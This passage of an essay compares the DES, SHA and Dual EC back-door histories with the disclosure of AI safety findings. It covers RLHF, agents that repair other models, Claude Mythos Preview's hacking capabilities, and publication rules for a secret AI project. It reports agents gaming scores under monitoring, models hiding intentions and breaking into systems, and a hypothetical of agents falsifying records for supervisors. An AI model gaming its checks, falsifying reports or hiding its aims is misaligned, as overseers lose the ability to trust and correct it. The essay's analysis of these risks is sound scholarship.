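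NIST kept Dual EC in the standard. It wrote to Schneier that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. This was a weak defence, because nobody outside NSA would have expected to see such evidence even if the agency had the numbers. Users could in theory generate their own points, but NIST advised against it and wouldn't certify products that used them.

The standard had also changed in March 2007. In the 2006 version, the generator could mix extra input into its state between requests, which often stopped the back door from working. The new version updated the state once more at the end of each request, before any new input went in, so the holder of d could again recover a state and then only had to guess the input. The official reason for the change was to protect past outputs if someone stole the current state. Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler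 change that would have protected them without repairing the back door.

Like the correction to SHA, this revision to Dual EC added one small operation to a published standard, but it made users easier to spy on, whereas the SHA correction made them safer. The SHA correction got attention the day NIST announced it. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, Tanja Lange noticed the Dual EC change in January 2014, nearly seven years after it was made. Two other researchers had seen that the extra step was important to the back door but hadn't realised it was a later addition.

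### The reporting of 2013

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual EC, and that the agency had privately called its work to get the standard adopted internationally "a challenge in finesse". In December Reuters reported that NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in its BSAFE software.

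Dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual EC, although most experts had assumed that nobody used it after 2007. Bernstein and colleagues worked with seven others to test how easily the holder of d could break TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. They didn't know the real d, so they replaced P and Q with points of their own. A small cluster of computers then recovered the generator's state from a connection in under three seconds for one version of BSAFE and in about an hour for another.

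NIST (2013) reopened the standard for public comment that September. It dropped Dual EC from the draft in April 2014 and from the final standard in 2015. Even then, NIST mentioned only "concerns that it might contain a weakness". The affair led NIST to review how it develops cryptographic standards, according to Dark Reading.

NSA's account comes mainly from Richard George, a former technical director there. He said in May 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual EC for its own use, expected nobody else to choose anything so slow, and was happy for others to use different constants. His account doesn't explain the payment to RSA Security or why NSA stopped Johnson from discussing an openly generated Q. George also said that nobody had shown in practice that someone who generated the constants could recover the state, but the TLS researchers had posted a paper demonstrating this the month before.

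No public document contains d or shows NSA using it, but the rest of the evidence makes it hard to believe that the agency threw d away.

### Why the three cases looked alike

DES, SHA and Dual EC gave outsiders a similar problem. NSA had shaped or supplied part of a public standard, and nobody would fully explain that part:

| Standard | What outsiders saw | What they weren't told | What the explanation would have revealed |
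|---|---|---|---|
| DES, 1977 | S-boxes with odd structure | The design rules | Differential cryptanalysis |
| SHA, 1994 | A one-bit rotation | The flaw it corrected | A faster way to find collisions in SHA-0 |
| Dual EC, 2006 | The points P and Q | How NSA chose them | Nothing useful to an attacker, if the choice was honest |

Dual EC almost certainly had a back door, unlike DES, which had been wrongly suspected of having a trap door. In both cases, NSA had a plausible reason for silence because it routinely classified its methods. It told the committee drafting the Dual EC standard that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way", which could also have described its work on the S-boxes. In *Is there a backdoor in NIST's SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007), two contributors who had seen the same presentation disagreed. One was appalled at NSA's conduct, while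 the other thought that reaction unfair and a back door unlikely.

NSA's willingness to use a standard wasn't a reliable sign that the standard was secure, either. In 1994 the Defense Department approved SHA for signing some classified data. This was mildly reassuring, because enemy mathematicians might find any flaw in SHA. But only someone who knows d can use the back door in Dual EC, so NSA could use the generator safely and still spy on everyone else who used it.

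By the end of 2007, though, the case against Dual EC was much stronger than the case against DES had been. Critics of DES could never say how a trap door in the S-boxes would work, whereas Shumow and Ferguson had described the one in Dual EC exactly. IBM also couldn't explain its S-boxes without revealing an attack, but NSA could have replaced Q with an openly generated point and revealed nothing (see the last column of the table). When an honest designer would lose so little by explaining, refusing to explain is a bad sign. NSA's stated reason was that existing devices already used its points, but NIST could have certified those devices and recommended a new Q for everyone else.

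Outsiders finally told the cases apart using evidence that NSA didn't control. For DES and SHA, they rediscovered the attacks and could test whether NSA's choices made those attacks harder. Such tests can show that a change is a repair, but they can't find d for Dual EC. The decisive evidence there came from leaked memos, reporting on a secret contract, and e-mails that NIST released after the scandal.

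### Constants and contests in public

A designer can avoid the suspicion about Q by publishing an arbitrary string, hashing it, and using the result to determine Q, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. Since the designer didn't start from a secret d, finding one would require solving the hard problem. Certicom's patent application described this method before NIST adopted Dual EC.

Public derivation is less effective if the designer secretly knows that some fraction of possible constants are weak. If one in a million is weak, he can try a million harmless-looking strings and publish one that produces a weak constant. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, analysed this kind of sabotage for elliptic curves and found that the computation it requires depends partly on what the public will accept as a reasonable choice.

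The method wouldn't have worked for DES, because random S-boxes are weak. To derive good ones publicly, IBM would have had to publish its rules for rejecting bad ones, which it was keeping secret.

NIST could avoid this difficulty when it replaced DES, because differential and linear cryptanalysis were by then public. In 1997 it invited cryptographers anywhere to submit ciphers for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted and published 15 entries, which anyone could attack for about two years, including rival teams with a strong incentive to find flaws. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Its single S-box comes from a short formula that the designers explained. For any input difference, the most likely output difference has a probability of only 1 in 64, compared with up to 1 in 4 in DES. NIST ran a similar competition from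 2007 to 2012 to find a new hash function.

A competition needs enough skilled outsiders, so NBS couldn't have run one like this in 1973, when its first request for ciphers produced so little. A competition also protects users better against a planted weakness than against one that outsiders haven't found. Entrants choose their own constants and have to justify them, so an agency has little chance to insert a point like Q. But if NSA had known an attack on Rijndael that no outsider had thought of, it could have kept quiet and let the contest run.

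## AI safety findings that also show what a system can do

A safety finding is a result about how to make an AI system behave as intended, or how dangerous the system is. Some also contain capability information, meaning they show what a system can do or help others build one that can do the same. Such findings resemble the DES design rules, from which a reader could learn how to strengthen one cipher and, with some thought, how to attack others.

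Publication can reveal capability information just by showing that something is possible, as Shamir did in 1989 when he demonstrated an attack on eight-round DES without explaining it. A finding can also show how to do something, as rules S-7 and S-8 would have done, or where a weakness lies, as the one-bit correction to SHA did. A rival company with its own researchers and computers may only need to know that an approach works. A criminal can do little with that knowledge, but can do a lot with the location of an unrepaired flaw.

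### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. Alignment researchers at OpenAI then applied it to language models, because a model that has only learned to predict the next word on a web page has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI's alignment team turned GPT-3, the company's large language model, into a set of models called InstructGPT:

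1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked the model's answers to some 33,000 requests, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings.
3. The team trained the first model to give answers that the reward model scored highly, using 31,000 requests and no further human labels.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples to follow. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should add nothing to its source, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT also produced about 25%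 less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased. Its scores on some standard tests fell, which Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They reversed most of the drop by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

These results were as interesting to businesses as to safety researchers. Ouyang and colleagues defined alignment as acting in accordance with the user's intention, which is also what customers pay for. Rivals who read the paper learned that a modest amount of human labelling did more for users than making the model a hundred times larger. They also got the method, including the size of each dataset and a way to limit the side effects. The paper even told them about the market, reporting that 45.6% of customers' requests were for generated text and only 3.5% for classification, and that models trained on academic collections of tasks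 served these customers worse.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, had worked on RLHF at OpenAI since 2017 and later defended that work. He recalls that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it. Much of the purpose of the work was therefore to show that it was possible. He also argues that more ambitious safety methods need the same techniques, and that developers would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. If safety researchers had held back, he thinks, people would have underestimated what the models could do and later corrected their views more abruptly. He roughly guessed that his work up to 2020 made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

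Christiano's critics point to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022 and which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later. One critic attributed most of its success to RLHF and thought it had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. He also recalled that people who worked on RLHF used to say it might well not happen without them, which is hard to reconcile with calling it inevitable. Christiano answered that doing something earlier matters even if others would have done it later. He credited ChatGPT's success more to its free, convenient chat window and to progress in the underlying models than to RLHF. Neither had a way to measure how much ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of advanced AI, but Christiano guessed one to four weeks and the critic guessed eight to sixteen.

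The weakest part of Christiano's defence is his claim that imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF. In tests that Ouyang and colleagues published in 2022, labellers preferred the fully trained model to one trained only by imitation in 73% of comparisons. That figure doesn't measure how strongly they preferred it, but it is a large margin for a product. His claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway is stronger, because earlier papers had already applied the same three steps to summarising text. The 2022 paper mainly added proof that the method worked on paying customers' requests.

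Withholding the recipe for preference training would no longer protect anything. Meta's Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons, and the openly published Tülu 3 pipeline used about 300,000 preference pairs. By 2025 researchers were proposing alternatives such as consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way when a prompt adds flattery or a disguise. Later work found that this can entrench bad habits the model already has. Preference training is now so common that AI agents choose it themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that 95% of the methods its agents proposed against power seeking used preference training, mostly in a simpler form that needs no reward model. The agents usually took their training examples from the model they were correcting and labelled them by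 fixed rules, largely without human feedback.

### AI agents that repair other models

Chen and colleagues carried out this study at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They wanted to know whether AI agents could find ways to correct bad behaviour in other models without a human directing the research. They chose ten kinds of failure for which tests already existed:

| Failure | Behaviour |
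|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandoning the truth because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Acting covertly or harmfully to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Stating, under pressure, something the model knows to be false |
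| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what it doesn't know |

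Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They began with a literature survey compiled by four other agents. In each round, an agent read what the others had tried, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result. The rules forbade agents from copying behaviour from a stronger model or using any test data.

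The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, which penalises uneven improvement. For example, a method that closes 81% of the gap on one of two tests and 1% on the other has a geometric mean of only 9%, although the ordinary average is 41%. The evaluators also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

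According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on another test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they helped with almost every failure in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose their own methods. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. For deception, Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and humans closed 20%. The human figure is the average of six people's ideas, however, and according to the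 same summary, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

The contest was also uneven because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at the leading companies might have done better. In a more informative experiment, they started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 more. The two groups did about equally well, so at least on problems like these, the agents didn't need an expert to choose their starting point.

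### Why a repair is also evidence of automated research

The agents in this study did most of what a machine-learning researcher does. They read papers, chose an idea, wrote the code, trained a model, looked at the result and tried again. Little in this process besides the tests and some of the rules is specific to alignment. A developer who replaced the deception tests with tests of programming or mathematics would have a system for making models more capable. Chen and colleagues didn't try this, so their results don't show how well it would work.

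There is some reason to think the agents would work at least as well on capability research. They need a quick and reliable score, and capability research often has one, because researchers can test whether a program runs correctly. Many of the hardest alignment problems have no such score. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain". Their study may therefore be better evidence that AI can speed up ordinary AI development than that it can solve the safety problems people fear most.

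A second experiment came closer to AI building its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a combined audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

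Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only these ten failures, with tests that only approximate behaviour in real use. They checked only a few capabilities for damage and didn't find out whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. The smaller models in the main study also needed only half an hour of training per attempt. Failures that appear only when an agent works for days would take much longer to study, so an agent studying them could try far fewer ideas.

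A rival already knew that AI could do some AI research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) had reported in April that frontier models were contributing to their successors, and in March Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had released an agent that corrects safety failures in other models. From the August study, a rival would have learned only that such agents were more capable than previously shown, since they could work across ten problems and outscore experienced people.

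It revealed more about method. Anthropic published the software that runs the agents, and the paper reports which parts of it seem to matter. Without the shared forum, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, and without the literature survey it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each figure comes from a single run, so the evidence is weak, but it could still save a rival some experiments. The cost figures are also useful. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150.

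In its summary, Anthropic boasts that the 2,400 examples are roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training. If that ratio compares numbers of examples, the normal training uses more than 30 million, which gives competitors an estimate of its size.

The study also describes the agents' attempts to cheat, which the monitors found in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Publishing this helps other developers build monitors, but it also shows what these monitors can catch. Anthropic concedes that future models may hide their intentions better.

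The safety result could have been published without most of the capability information. The repairs, such as training data that makes a small model less sycophantic, reveal almost nothing about automated research. The capability information is in the account of how the agents found them. But other developers need that account to use the agents to correct their own models, so withholding it would have denied the public much of the benefit, as withholding Cocks's encryption method did.

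### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but didn't plan to make it generally available because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it wasn't also selling.

A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell has a commercial reason to exaggerate, so independent tests mattered. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, soon published some. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network that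 would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview by May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version succeeded in six of ten attempts on the same network and three of ten on "Cooling Tower", which the first version had failed to complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 weren't necessarily wrong, because some of the early tests used the weaker version.

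AISI also estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured in an expert's working time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The new pace is uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them. The simulated networks were also easy targets, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

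Publishing the findings about Claude Mythos Preview warned defenders and also showed attackers what the model could do, and it is hard to see how anyone could have separated the two. A company won't rearrange its security budget over an AI developer's vague statement that risks are rising, so the developer has to say what has changed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, from a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. It also reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for attacks in the evening and found them finished the next morning. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's team says that the model's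 skill at building complete attacks worried it more than its skill at finding flaws.

Anthropic couldn't quietly repair the world's software the way IBM had hardened DES, because thousands of separate companies and volunteers maintain that software, and their users have to install the repairs.

Carlini and colleagues report that they did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack software, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This may be the most useful part of their account to rival developers, who could conclude that continuing their current work would produce the same ability. But defenders and governments needed to know this even more, because it meant that other developers would produce such models whether they intended to or not.

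AISI's results also showed that spending more on tokens, the word fragments by which developers measure a model's use, improves performance. On the simulated network, Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who concludes that defenders must now spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Attackers can likewise conclude that they need to outspend defenders.

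### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic was much stricter about disclosing where the weaknesses were. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that over 99% of all the flaws it found remained unrepaired. They described a few that maintainers had already fixed, such as a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They kept the details of the rest private until maintainers could repair them, for at most 90 plus 45 days after reporting each one.

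Carlini and colleagues withheld documents, which made their claims hard to check, so they used the hash function SHA-3 to publish digests of some of them. Nobody can work out a document from its digest, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the digest and confirm that the company had that exact text in April. Until then, the digests prove nothing about what the documents contain, and the researchers admit that the files could be empty. If the technique had existed in 1973, GCHQ could have published a digest then and later used it to answer the people who doubted its retyped papers.

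The total number of flaws the model found is less certain than the individual examples. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic's figure of thousands depends on the unreviewed reports being about as good. AISI's tests support the claim that the model is skilled, but they can't confirm the total.

The list of digests gives the rough subject of each document, such as web browsers, a phone's lock screen and cryptography libraries. An attacker learns very little from this, because he would look for flaws in those places anyway. He learns much more from a published repair, such as the SHA correction. Outsiders needed years to exploit that hint, but Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could build a working attack by itself from a flaw's public number and the corrected code, in one case in under a day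 and for less than $2,000. People therefore have much less time to install an update before attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes.

The account also explains how the team searched for flaws, but this revealed little because the procedure was simple and most of the capability was in the model, which Anthropic did not release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that received access at the start to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 others that maintain important software also got access.

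This gave the defenders a short head start. By May GPT-5.5 had taken over AISI's simulated network in three of ten attempts, as many as Mythos Preview had in April. The announcement can hardly have caused GPT-5.5's result, since training a model takes longer than a few weeks. AI was also getting rapidly better at finding flaws before Mythos Preview appeared, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, so competitors probably learned little that they wouldn't soon have discovered from their own models. Anthropic widened access on 6 October 2026 by opening an expanded programme to security professionals who qualify.

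The warning therefore seems to have been worth publishing. News that such attacks were possible would have come out within months anyway, and Anthropic mostly withheld the flaws themselves, which were dangerous to reveal. This judgement depends on competitors having been close behind. If Anthropic had been five years ahead, competitors would have learned much more from the same announcement.

### Findings that reveal little

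Not every safety finding has this problem. In its analysis of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company couldn't identify a single cause. It found that biased reasoning had become less common in its later models, and suspected that changes to their training were responsible. It has since added tests of what a model does when it can't succeed within the rules, including a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up.

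If a model broke into something, the incident may show what the model can do, but the lesson about the audits reveals nothing more about its abilities. Another developer can adopt the new test immediately without learning anything about how to make a model better at hacking. The analysis shows where Anthropic's audits had been weak, but an outsider would have trouble using this, and the company had already added tests for it.

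An argument about why a plan might fail can reveal even less about what a system can do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that honest AI agents could produce alignment research that looks convincing but contains serious errors. It sets aside cases where agents sabotage the research or openly fail to find a solution. Much alignment work consists of vague tasks that are hard to check, so the agents and their supervisors could miss the same mistakes. A developer might then release a dangerous model, sincerely believing it was safe.

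A rival who reads this learns no technique or target. If it affects their plans at all, it should make them slower to trust safety research that their own agents produce.

The argument reveals so little partly because it includes no experiment. If researchers had agents write flawed safety papers and showed that experts accepted them, the warning would be more persuasive, but the experiment would also prove that AI could mislead expert reviewers. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was persuasive for a similar reason, because the company had a model that could carry out the attacks.

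## What a secret AI project could release

Anthropic could decide for itself what to say about Claude Mythos Preview, but if a government built its most capable AI in a classified project, officials would need a rule for what its researchers could publish. One possible rule is to publish safety findings but withhold capabilities research. Outsiders would learn how to keep AI systems under control, but not how to build one as powerful as the project's. This would share more than was shared with DES, when the public got a strengthened cipher without the knowledge used to design it.

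### Proposals and objections

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 come close to this rule, but each covers only part of it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, gave the simplest version in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025*, he suggested that countries might be reluctant to share technology that makes AI more intelligent, but should be willing to share methods that make it safer. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* quotes his prediction that any country with a good way to prevent an AI takeover would be "very happy to share it".

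Hinton's version works only if a country can tell the two kinds of method apart. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a procedure for findings that contain both, a "disclosure ladder" with four levels:

- Researchers publish the code, the results and whatever data they legally can.
- They publish the study but cut out prompts, attack details or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that would reveal capabilities.
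- They show the restricted material only to vetted people, who try to reproduce the results.
- They announce that they are holding something back and why, then release it once the risk has fallen.

The last of these has a partial precedent. At the 1976 workshop on DES, Tuchman admitted that IBM was withholding its attacks, but nobody promised to release them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants developers to publish more. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He wants its developers to publish and keep updating a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system isn't endangering the public. He also wants them to publish their best internal scores on capability tests and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored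 access to the models they use internally, while still keeping the weights from terrorists. Kokotajlo used to think openness would intensify the race to build AGI, but now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway.

Publication gets less attention in plans for government projects. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) designs reporting rules for a project run by the US government. Reports of dangerous capabilities go to its board, named officials in the executive branch, internal auditors and a risk-monitoring team, but her list of recipients doesn't include the public. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for a project with nine founding countries, led by the United States. Other countries in good standing could buy access to some of its models and would receive part of the profits, but the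 treaty doesn't require the project to publish what it learns about safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes an allied project, with very strict security, and concedes that secrecy can leave facts and policies without enough debate or "sense-checking".

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers classifying sensitive AI research, including work done outside government, on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. That act was also the model for Inman's failed cryptography bill. Such a law could make safety findings harder to publish, because officials could classify an independent researcher's result if it contained capability information.

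Some objections concern the race that would probably produce a secret project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, takes time and resources away from safety research, and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that much safety research consists of evaluating risks, which works only if developers hold back when the results are bad. Racing also leaves less time to learn from each model, since a project that replaces its models twice as fast has half as long to use each one. A racing project might therefore have few safety findings to publish, even if its rule for publishing them were generous.

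These writers take their precedents mainly from nuclear weapons, and DES rarely comes up in the debate. It deserves more attention, because its designers had to decide whether they could publish a protection without revealing the attack. Designers of nuclear weapons seldom face that choice, since they have little protection to publish.

### Weighing attackers against defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a piece of research will do more for people who want to misuse a technology or for people trying to prevent misuse. For attackers, the answer depends on two things:

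- **Whether they would get the knowledge anyway.** They might discover it themselves or learn it from one another.
- **Whether they can use it.** They have to read and understand the research, and may need money or skills that it doesn't supply. They may also be able to turn defensive knowledge into an attack, which Shevlane and Dafoe call transferability.

The same two points apply to defenders. Publication also helps them more if it gets more people working on a solution, if a good solution exists, and if that solution is easy to spread.

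The people who gain most from a publication are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A released scientific insight is most useful to strong research groups, code helps weaker ones, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own.

The DES design rules could easily be applied to other ciphers, and outsiders were slow to discover differential cryptanalysis, the attack the rules guarded against. In 1977, the groups skilled enough to use the rules but unlikely to work them out alone probably included the smaller intelligence agencies and the companies that sold cipher machines. Soviet cryptanalysts may have been good enough not to need the help.

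Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against copying the publication habits of computer security. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and users' computers may install the fix automatically. Flaws in physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are even harder to change. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing computer-security research.

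Even a detector can help attackers. Grover is a model that writes fake news articles. When its developers filtered its output through their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the developers retrained the detector on many of them. A secret project that published its monitor for dishonest AI might similarly help someone train a model to evade it.

Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. They reject the argument that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same result.

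Shevlane and Dafoe call their analysis preliminary, and it responded to a debate about GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model. They leave out the scientific and economic benefits of publishing and deal mainly with deliberate misuse, whereas many alignment findings are about systems that cause harm nobody intended. They cover such accidents briefly in an appendix, which considers careless users instead of attackers. In these cases the defect is in the technology, so researchers can repair it directly, perhaps before they publish. The case for publishing many alignment findings is therefore stronger than their main conclusion suggests.

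Shevlane and Dafoe also count it as a benefit when publication helps defenders. NSA didn't, because its targets were foreign governments defending their messages. A secret AI project can use Shevlane and Dafoe's framework unchanged only if it wants its rivals to have safer AI.

### What rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, start with four worries a government has about doing safety research with a rival it doesn't trust. The research might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than it helps the government. It might reveal other secrets, such as weak points in the country's digital infrastructure. It might also let the rival do damage, for example by planting a back door in shared software.

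They apply these worries to four areas of research:

| Area | Example | What could go wrong | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a back door lets one side fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols | Agreeing which AI incidents developers should report | Countries push for standards that favour them | Easier |
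| Infrastructure | Building shared software or computers for safety research | The rival uses them to build more capable AI | Harder |
| Evaluation | Measuring a model's dangerous abilities | The rival learns how to get better performance from its own models | Harder |

The danger in the last row is real because testers try to find out the most that a model can do. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks. The instruction was useful for testing, and some developers later built it into their products.

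Verification and protocols rate well partly because they needn't involve new discoveries. A verification method can confirm a claim that both sides already understand, and a protocol mostly records what they both know. That makes these areas safe to share, but it also makes the result less useful as a guide for a secret project, whose findings are valuable because others don't have them. Bucknall and colleagues don't assess training methods for alignment as a separate area, though they cite training on human feedback as a safety technique that also improves performance. They rate the areas by judgement rather than by measuring what leaked from past projects, and they leave the benefits of cooperation in each area to later research.

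The United States and China have since begun with the kind of cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues considered easier. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about dangerous incidents. Experts told VOA they didn't expect technological cooperation, and one thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that he also expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Neither report mentions sharing methods for making a model safe.

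### One finding, six releases

Suppose a classified project trains AI agents on engineering tasks that last several weeks, and discovers that in 8% of tasks the agents falsify the records their supervisors check. The project had been rewarding agents only for the finished work, so it adds a second model that scores their records at regular checkpoints without seeing how the work turned out. The rate of falsification falls to 0.5%. But the checkpoint scores also show the agents sooner which steps were useful, so they learn the same skills with half the computing power.

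This invented remedy is both a safety method and a recipe for cheaper training. The project has at least six options:

| Option | What the project discloses | Whom it protects | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected product without reasons | The finished agent, for outsiders to use | The agent's users | DES supports it, because users were safe from a secret attack. The weak ciphers that others designed in the meantime warn against it. |
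| Method without evidence | The checkpoints, but not the failure or the test results | Developers who copy the method correctly | The SHA correction supports it, because the repair came years before a published attack. It left other designers guessing what the repair was for. |
| Evidence without method | The 8% failure rate and a test for falsified records | People who can avoid or check such agents | Shamir's unexplained attack on eight-round DES in 1989 was a useful warning, but gave designers no repair. |
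| Delayed release | A promise now, everything later | The project's own users at first, then everyone | Coppersmith's paper and GCHQ's disclosure warn that secrecy can outlast its purpose. |
| Release to selected parties | Everything, to vetted developers or governments | Users of those parties' systems | American help with Soviet nuclear locks supports it. The Senate inquiry into DES warns that outsiders may distrust a private review. |
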